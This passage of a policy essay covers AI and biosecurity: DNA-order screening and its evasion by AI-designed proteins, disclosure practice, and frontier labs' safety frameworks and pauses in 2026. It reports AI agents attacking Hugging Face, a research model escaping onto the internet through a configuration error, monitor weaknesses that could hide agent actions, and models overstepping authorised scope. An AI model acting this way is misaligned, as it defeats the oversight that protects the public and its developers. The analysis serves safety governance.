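*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, an article from July 2026, describes how the companies check orders. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for review. Suppliers may also check whether the customer's institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus that suppliers should not send to a private flat.

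In a study published in Science in October 2025, a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software used to screen DNA orders often failed to recognise. The software looked for resemblance to known threats, so it could miss altered versions that might still work. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

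Before then, Microsoft had told the US government and the makers of the screening software in confidence. The makers repaired their products while the finding was still secret. After the repair, the tools caught, on average, about 97 percent of the altered proteins that seemed most likely to work. If each design had the same chance of slipping through, someone who submitted 30 would get about one past the software, which could be enough, and set off about 29 alarms. Whether the alarms stop that person depends on how the supplier responds to them.

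### How well the repair has held

In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported a harder test of the repaired software in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They tested whether it could still recognise the altered designs when a customer ordered only pieces of them. They used about 5,500 designs based on dangerous proteins, plus about 1,000 harmless sequences to measure false alarms.

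Two of the four tools did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both improved. Wittmann and colleagues scored the tools using the Matthews correlation coefficient, a standard statistic that accounts for both false alarms and misses. It runs from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and 0 is no better than guessing. The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on the shortest pieces that, under US guidance, suppliers should be able to check. Tools with those scores can still make a fair number of mistakes, and a tool that is good at catching traditional threats may be worse at catching redesigned ones.

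Laboratory work is also somewhat reassuring. Wittmann and several other scientists tested the whole process with harmless proteins, which let them study the danger without creating it. They found evidence that current AI tools may not be good enough to design a protein that both works and evades the repaired software.

Wittmann and colleagues predict that software of this type will become less effective as protein design improves. *Beyond sequence similarity*, from May 2026, argues for software that predicts what a protein would do instead of checking what it resembles, and suggests starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. People have begun to build such tools, but according to Wittmann and colleagues none is ready for use. In January 2024, David Baker and George Church, two prominent American biologists, called for collecting and storing the DNA sequences of artificial proteins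 for use in screening, as Hunter (2024) reports in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*. Such records could also help investigators trace a dangerous protein to whoever ordered it, but only if the order went through a supplier that kept them.

The 2026 team included employees of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and of organisations that make screening software. The repair was possible mainly because they took part, since an outside regulator could have found the gap but could not have rewritten four companies' products. Their involvement also means that some of the people judging the tools work for the firms that make or use them. The article refers to the tools only by number, which hides the weaker ones from attackers but also means that a university choosing a supplier cannot tell whose software did worst.

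### The comparison with software flaws

Microsoft's private warning followed the custom for software flaws, which is to tell the maker before the public. Security researchers often give the maker 90 days before they publish, because without a deadline some companies would never fix the flaw. A private warning suited DNA screening because there were few important software makers, all of them could change their products, and none had much to gain by ignoring the problem.

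Confidential disclosure only helps when the recipient can remove the danger. It would not have suited the drug-discovery experiment, because there was no maker to tell. This also limits its use for frontier models, where a proposed scheme for reporting dangerous capabilities would require finding the right defender for each one.

After a repair, security researchers usually publish the technical details, because the details do little damage once customers have installed the update, and other people can learn from them. But the designs in the DNA study, if they work at all, stay dangerous, because some suppliers may not use the repaired software and no update can make a toxin harmless. A deadline would also have been hard to enforce, since publishing the details to punish a slow company could have put everybody at risk.

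Microsoft's team never released the most sensitive material openly. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds it and decides who may see it. Applicants must say who they are and why they want it, and the conditions are stricter for more hazardous material. IBBIS also controls access to the data from the 2026 study by Wittmann and colleagues, who wrote that the data "represent a potential information hazard". Anyone who wants to check their results must first ask IBBIS.

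Letting IBBIS decide who sees the data is better than publishing it openly, which would have helped attackers, or keeping it completely secret, which would have left other scientists unable to check Microsoft's claims. But it gives power to an unelected private body. An IBBIS employee co-wrote both studies, and Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to keep the arrangement running, so a critic of the research has to apply to an organisation with a stake in it. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but this would be easier to judge if it published how many requests it refuses and why.

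### Suppliers that ship anyway

Screening software works only if suppliers use it and act on its warnings. Quillette (2026) describes an earlier test of companies' actual screening, in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped an order that should have made them suspicious. Only one recognised a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Thirteen of the suppliers tested belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's voluntary biosecurity body, and twelve of them sent the material without question.

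This is a worse failure than the one Microsoft found, and AI had nothing to do with it. The test predates the repair, so some suppliers may have improved since. But better pattern matching would not fix a company that does not ask who its customer is. The members of the consortium had also specifically promised to be careful. Their failure is some of the clearest evidence in this field against premise 5, that non-state actors will use their advantages in the public interest. The suppliers had the access and most of the skill, but they seem to have lacked a strong enough reason to spend time and risk annoying customers.

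A law could give suppliers a reason to screen orders. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*, an article from April 2026, notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening. Most of these measures fall well short of requiring every supplier to screen. Britain published guidance in 2024. The American framework of the same year expected scientists who receive federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise it. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening that December, as part of a wider law on biotechnology. Few countries, if any, have a law in force that makes every supplier screen every order.

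*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, from February 2026, says that complexity and expense have deterred international action on screening DNA synthesis, and that countries do not want to put their own companies at a disadvantage. AI developers face the same collective action problem. The article presents a free, automated screening system as a solution, since a rule that costs suppliers very little is easier to impose. It also argues that members of the Biological Weapons Convention may already have an obligation to require such screening, because the treaty requires them to take "any necessary measures" to prevent people from making biological weapons on their territory. But "necessary" is open to interpretation, and a government that wanted to avoid the duty could easily say that its voluntary guidance was enough.

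### Promises by protein designers

Scientists who build AI tools for biology have also made rules for themselves. In March 2024 a group of protein designers, with Baker among its leaders, published commitments that more than 100 scientists later signed. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to do more harm than good, to report worrying practices, and to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders.

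The promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders is the most useful because it does not depend on anyone judging their own motives. If enough laboratories kept to it, suppliers that do not screen would lose business. However, a laboratory has to know whether its supplier really screens, and membership of the industry consortium is weak evidence of this, since nearly every member in the test shipped the order. Nobody checks whether the signatories keep their word either, and people who intend harm will not sign. The commitments are aimed at careless colleagues, which is reasonable given how rarely scientists at Spiez had considered misuse.

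Developers of biological models have also tried to make them less dangerous by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA that can design new genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. They hoped this would make the model bad at designing such viruses. *Governance strategies for biological AI* (Lu and Lewis, 2025) includes such choices during development among the ways to reduce risk. Companies that keep a model on their own servers can also make it refuse certain requests, but Evo 2 is open, so anyone can download and change it. In November 2025 James Black and colleagues reported that they could partly undo the omission in a downloaded copy. Leaving out data therefore makes misuse harder mainly for people without much expertise.

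It is also hard to tell how well these measures work. A tester can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it is dangerous, but Lu and Lewis point out that a biological model's output often has to be tested in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it does anything. Thoroughly testing whether a model can design a pathogen would mean making the pathogen. Scientists can use harmless stand-ins, as they did for the DNA study, though the results may not fully apply to the dangerous versions. Claims that a biological model is safe or dangerous often rest on weaker evidence than similar claims about a chatbot.

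Lu and Lewis complain more broadly that calling biological AI "dual-use" encourages governments to think only about limiting harm. They want public money for work that companies neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, from April 2026, gives examples of the same tools helping with defence, by detecting dangerous agents or designing treatments that bind to a virus. Lu and Lewis make a fair point about priorities, but the benefits do not reduce the need for screening, since scientists can design antibiotics perfectly well when software checks their DNA orders.

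Two of their proposals would also help with the risks. Governments would provide standard tests for dangerous capabilities, so that each developer does not have to invent its own, and would require developers to follow the norms that scientists have agreed among themselves. Such a requirement could make the 2024 commitments legally binding while leaving people who understand protein design to write most of the rules.

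### What universities teach and reward

All of this relies on scientists noticing that their work could be misused, and universities do little to prepare them. Boulanin and colleagues held five workshops with graduate students and four roundtables with faculty, mostly in AI, robotics and related subjects. They report that science and engineering courses rarely teach students how to assess possible misuse. New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn are exceptions that have made some effort to include ethics and responsible innovation. In 2022, Brackmann and colleagues found a similar gap in the life sciences, where many courses covered research ethics but often neglected scientists' wider responsibilities.

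Large universities often have a board that can advise on misuse, export controls and ethics. Researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and the ordinary publishing process doesn't require them to consider misuse first. Junior researchers in particular often publish without consulting the board, sometimes even when they have a duty to do so. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of an algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. A student who posts it on a public website makes it available to armies and criminals as well as to other students.

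The reward system makes the problem worse. Young scientists need publications to get jobs, and promotion committees give no credit for a month spent working out whether a paper could help someone do harm, let alone for leaving a paper unpublished. The two cases in chemistry and biology may mislead because the scientists involved were rewarded. Urbina and colleagues became famous, and Microsoft's team published in one of the world's leading journals. A dramatic demonstration of danger can be very good for a career, but quietly checking ordinary work and removing a risky detail is not, even though it may prevent more harm.

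This evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey, and Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that they could cover only a little of the academic world. Students who attend a workshop on peace and security are probably more interested in the subject than most, so the usual level of awareness may be lower.

Scientists who notice a problem have more choices than publishing everything or nothing. They can ask peer reviewers to look for possible misuse, release a less capable version of their software, or make sure collaborators will not pass on sensitive material. They can also publish the general idea and leave out the details. Boulanin and colleagues cite the drug-discovery article as an example of this. Leaving out details works best when other people can benefit without them. It is less suitable for a new medical tool, which doctors and other scientists must be able to inspect and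 use.

### The chemical weapons body and AI companies

The OPCW has 193 member states and inspectors who can check whether countries keep to the ban on chemical weapons. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI affects the treaty. According to *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026), the organisation recognises that AI is already changing chemical research and is concerned that the same tools could make harmful chemicals easier to design. It is consulting companies and universities, running training programmes, and encouraging its members to develop common norms. It would like AI developers to take part.

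Sofi notes that the OPCW can ask, but not yet require, a company in San Francisco to submit its tests for review, reveal what its own testers found, or consult inspectors before releasing a model. Meanwhile, AI companies are hiring their own specialists. Anthropic advertised for someone with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. Sofi compares these employees to arms inspectors who answer to a chief executive instead of a treaty. They have no formal duty to tell the OPCW what they find, and the company can overrule or dismiss them.

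He also thinks that developers have focused on engineered pandemics and paid less attention to chemical attacks, which would kill fewer people but are easier to carry out. Companies' published policies set fairly detailed thresholds for biological risks, but outsiders can learn much less about how a model performs on chemical risks. Inspectors with decades of experience would be well placed to judge whether companies are testing for the right things.

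Sofi wants developers to be legally required to submit their tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to an outside body qualified to assess them. For chemical weapons, the OPCW is the natural candidate, but its treaty gives it authority over states rather than companies. The requirement would have to come from national law, above all in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The US government could also ask developers to share their results with the OPCW voluntarily. This would be quicker, and companies already share far more sensitive information with government evaluators. But they would need to be sure that the OPCW could keep the results secret from 193 governments, at least a few of which might misuse them.

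## Company safety frameworks and restricted releases

AI companies hire chemical weapons specialists to test models against limits the companies set themselves. Each company publishes its limits in a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities its models might have and the safeguards it says it will apply to them. Companies can change these frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Six weeks later, it withheld its most capable model from the public because of a danger that its framework's thresholds did not cover.

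### From capability threshold to published report

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The original policy relied on if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky defends, which paired each dangerous capability with a safeguard.

The "if" in an if-then commitment is a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. A higher one describes a model that could help expert teams do far more damage than COVID-19 did. The policy also covers AI systems in a position to sabotage safety work, for instance by manipulating how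 a company trains their successors, and systems that could greatly speed up AI research. A model would reach the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The company then has to test whether a model has crossed a threshold, and in biology the tests have been inconclusive. In a post explaining its latest policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions about viruses well may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

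In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level") without being sure that it needed them. They are aimed mainly at people with modest skills who want chemical or biological weapons. The main safeguard is a pair of classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers and pays outsiders to look for ways around them. It also guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

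The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Afterwards they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that chooses some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve a decision only when it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. A drug company's chief executive also decides when a product is ready, but a regulator can then refuse to approve it.

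Anthropic publishes a partly redacted Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one risk assessment, and Claude is also the family of models being assessed. The report also lists changes since the previous report to two thresholds, one for AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

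Alongside these reports, Anthropic sets itself public safety goals, which it calls targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks one of them as complete in October, almost three months early. For this goal, the company built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the efforts of paid outsiders between April and September. The system is useful, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

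### The promise to pause

The 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The promise was meant to put pressure on Anthropic's staff, who could not launch a model until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that governments would eventually turn such policies into law.

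Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do useful research on safety.

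Anthropic calls pausing a collective action problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that pauses alone hurts itself, but Anthropic claims that it could also hurt the public, because the total danger depends on every developer's models and careless developers would take the lead. If so, even a company that cared only about the public would refuse to pause alone.

That conclusion holds only if rivals carry on instead of following the example, and if having a careful company at the front makes the others safer. Elsewhere, Anthropic is optimistic that rivals will follow its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread through competition. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost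 always become more interested in it. Both claims could be true if rivals copy cheap practices and ignore expensive ones, since a classifier costs much less than six months without a new model. In that case, example is least likely to work for the safeguard that Anthropic gave up, and only a rule that applies to everyone would replace it.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it abandoned the promise before rivals had tested it. One executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor reports, and a board member compared the old policy to tying oneself to the mast. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for dropping the promise, because people tie themselves to a mast when they expect to want to leave it later.

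Anthropic's other reasons were that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the protections its future models might need looked impossible for one company to build. It cites a RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights, according to which the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The last of these reasons is the strongest, because keeping the promise could have meant stopping indefinitely, though a critic could answer that the promise was meant for exactly that case.

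In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He also thinks the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model at the research threshold, it will hold back until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained the risk, it will wait until it can do the same. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless, which is the most worrying case and perhaps the most likely.

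Anthropic does well on Karnofsky's test of how often a company revises its framework. It published version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0, and revised its thresholds again by August. These revisions are harder to welcome because version 3.0 removed the most demanding commitment, although it also introduced Risk Reports and required an outside review of some of them.

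### Mythos Preview and the chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. None of the four thresholds in the February policy concerns hacking, so the most important restriction Anthropic imposed that year seems to have come from its executives' judgement and owed little to the policy.

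Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose the partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Most of the best-known make software or run services that millions of people depend on, so they were sensible choices, but Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic.

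The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute that month also supported the claim that the model was dangerous.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding flaws had been the slow part of the work, but now people could not check, report and repair them fast enough. One early success was repairing a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

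By early June, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or about 6 percent, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. At a rate of 97 every two months, they would need almost three years to fix them all. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and maintainers tend to begin with the worst problems. The count also leaves out repairs that large companies made to their own products. But many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and better tools for finding flaws don't give them more time for repairs.

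On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work with the US government, the security industry and open-source maintainers before the expansion, so the company was by then taking outside advice, though it still set the conditions for joining.

Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead over rivals. If that is accurate, the company did roughly what it had warned against in its February policy by holding back alone while others moved forward. Nothing obviously terrible followed for safety or for Anthropic's business.

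### Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable protection, and that the company stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A written threshold thus led to a restriction within about a day, which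 is how a safety framework is supposed to work.

Further tests removed most of the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model got through a hardened browser's defences and ran commands on the underlying computer. The model also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary account complete control. This is much firmer evidence than Anthropic has for biology, because an attack on a browser clearly succeeds or fails and can be tested without growing a virus.

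OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Most customers would get a version that refuses dangerous requests, while a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld the whole model in the case of Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safety work was meant to stop malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

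This kind of restriction depends on how reliably the model refuses forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, and a determined attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also uses classifiers and stricter rules for suspicious accounts, which may stop requests that the model doesn't refuse.

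OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56 percent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the attack, and a model may behave differently in a situation its developer has not thought of.

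### The pauses of 2026

By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed work on several occasions.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview | February to June, by Amodei's account | 7 April |
| OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
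| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Around 1 September |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Late September; the restart on 23 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date given | 28 September, from a press report |
| Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | 26 October in part; 30 November in full |

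The training pauses of July to September followed accidents. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links Anthropic's pause to two incidents reported in late July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used the pause to monitor agents more closely and isolate their test environments.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors. When it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff who saw the agents' message board in June could not have let the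 test continue unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

The new defences did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Training resumed on 1 October.

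OpenAI revealed only on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, also reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

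The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The decision was probably harder than a short pause in training, since the company gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks.

These pauses weaken the argument that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down and remained among the leaders. However, their training pauses lasted weeks, while a serious failure of safeguards might require months or years. The two companies also slowed at about the same time, after similar scares, so each lost less ground by waiting. Pausing would be harder for a company that had to do it alone and had no recent accident to cite when explaining the decision to investors.

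### Anthropic's threshold and share listing in November

In a 2 November filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In an updated filing on 10 November, it told investors to treat the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report based on Gizmodo's coverage. The company was responding partly to its forecast of what the next generation of models would do, and did not claim that its models could improve themselves without people.

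Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, confirms that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy just before its shares began trading on 19 November. For a model at this threshold, the February version of the policy calls for complete records of important development work, much stronger protection against theft, and Risk Reports that outsiders review. It calls for a delay at this threshold only if Anthropic is clearly alone in the lead, which would be hard to show with OpenAI so close, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

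Anthropic slowed down somewhat. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

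Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a software engineer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research. Anthropic also launched new versions of its commercial models ten days before the listing, so customers had little reason to notice any restraint. Outsiders cannot audit the delay, as the blog says, but its author still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

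Securities law may therefore be a better check on some safety claims than anything in the frameworks. A company that lies about a pause takes a greater legal risk in a securities filing than in a blog post. But the law was written to protect investors, so it mostly covers dangers that might affect the share price, and it provides no way to determine whether a model is safe.

The listing may also make restraint harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* that public shareholders could increase the pressure on Anthropic to protect its lead. The early evidence is mixed. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day the longer delay became news, but an index provider added the company to its indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

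### Who should decide

When Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, it decided which companies could use the model to look for weaknesses in their defences and which had to wait. A hospital group or a foreign electricity company had no right to apply to anyone else for access. Even if Anthropic chose well, the arrangement is open to Hatheway's objection that the public should not have to rely on the discretion of a few executives, because safety would then depend on who happened to be in charge.

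No public body was ready in April to decide which partners should get the model. The US government's evaluators could test models only if the developers agreed, and the president signed his order on reviewing frontier models only on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement. Britain's institute could measure the danger but had no authority over an American company's release. If Anthropic had waited for a government to choose the partners, it would either have kept the model to itself for months, leaving the flaws unfixed, or released it to everyone.

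This is a better answer to the objection about withholding the model than to the one about choosing the partners. The United States and Britain both have cybersecurity agencies that already know which networks matter most and help coordinate repairs to software flaws. They could have drawn up the list of recipients, or at least heard appeals from organisations that Anthropic left out. Their list would have been imperfect, but someone answerable to voters would have had to defend it.

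Government involvement also carries risks. Hatheway thinks a review run by intelligence officials and influenced by the industry would be no better than leaving decisions to executives. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, is also uneasy about growing ties between frontier developers and national security agencies. An intelligence service might prefer that some flaws stay unfixed so it can use them against other countries.

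The companies do not defend their present power as permanent. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In its February policy, Anthropic also favours having outside bodies decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had long asked only for modest measures, such as transparency laws, because nothing more seemed possible. He added that Mythos Preview had helped to make the danger undeniable. Companies may find it easy to support rules that do not yet exist, but these positions make it harder for them to argue later that no government should interfere.

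### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Competing developers could reduce the danger by warning one another through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that cause concern. If one company finds a trick that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, for example, the others can check whether it works on their own chatbots.

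Members do not give each other their model weights, training methods or product plans. These are valuable secrets, and a thief who obtained the weights could remove the safeguards. Competition law also calls for caution, since rivals that agree on when to launch their products can look like a cartel. A warning that explains an attack in detail can also be dangerous if it leaks.

This limits what the forum can do about the collective action problem. To slow down together, companies would need to know who was about to train a more powerful model, how large it was and when it would be ready, but they have most reason to hide these facts. Sharing tricks and threats is easier because every member gains from better defences and nobody has to give up a lead. The forum can therefore help companies make their products safer, but it is poorly placed to decide whether they should build more powerful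 models.

Most warnings inside the forum are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how often members send them or how quickly. Because the exchange is among developers, potential victims such as banks and software hosts also get no direct warning from it. The coordinator in the 2024 disclosure proposal would have had a duty to tell those who needed to defend themselves.

### Small firms and open models

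Few companies can afford the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI have taken. Small and medium-sized firms told Boulanin and colleagues that they felt far less equipped than the major developers to deal with dual-use concerns in their daily work. This evidence comes mainly from private discussions with companies, so it cannot show how common the problem is. Their account is plausible, though, because a firm with twenty employees cannot have separate teams on call for safety, security and research, or spend a fifth of its computing budget on monitoring.

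Many small firms build their products on a large developer's model and get some of its safeguards, but a firm that makes its own specialised tool does not. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made its own drug-discovery software, which a framework designed for frontier developers would not have covered.

Boulanin and colleagues recommend that small firms use free online guidance and ask outside specialists to help assess their models. They also want industry bodies to write material for these firms and governments to pay for some of the help. A short checklist and an expert to call would probably help such a firm more than a hundred-page risk report. Large companies have less excuse, yet Boulanin and colleagues found that their efforts were inconsistent and that some revealed more about their methods than others.

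Even if the leading companies behaved perfectly, they would gain only limited time, because other developers publish the weights of models that are not far behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may be longer for a particular skill, such as breaking into browsers, and it changes with each release. But even if open models took a year from Mythos Preview's announcement to match its hacking ability, most of the open-source flaws reported by June 2026 would still be unfixed by then if maintainers kept fixing them at their early pace.

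Once an open model is published, its developer cannot refuse suspicious customers, monitor how people use the model or switch it off. Anthropic's thresholds call for strong defences against the theft of weights, but such defences are irrelevant to a model that anyone can download.

The head start from a restricted release is still worth having if defenders use it, and Glasswing's partners found and repaired serious flaws before the public had access to the model. Giving open-source maintainers money and staff would improve the next head start more than another few weeks of secrecy would, because the maintainers are now the slowest part of the process.

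## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Most of what the public knows about the pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves. Both have promised to make outsiders less reliant on company accounts. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators, who belong to an independent organisation but work inside the developer with nearly the same access as its employees. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Amodei also said that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

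By late November Anthropic had given one evaluator most of what Amodei described, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four.

### Four days with Astra

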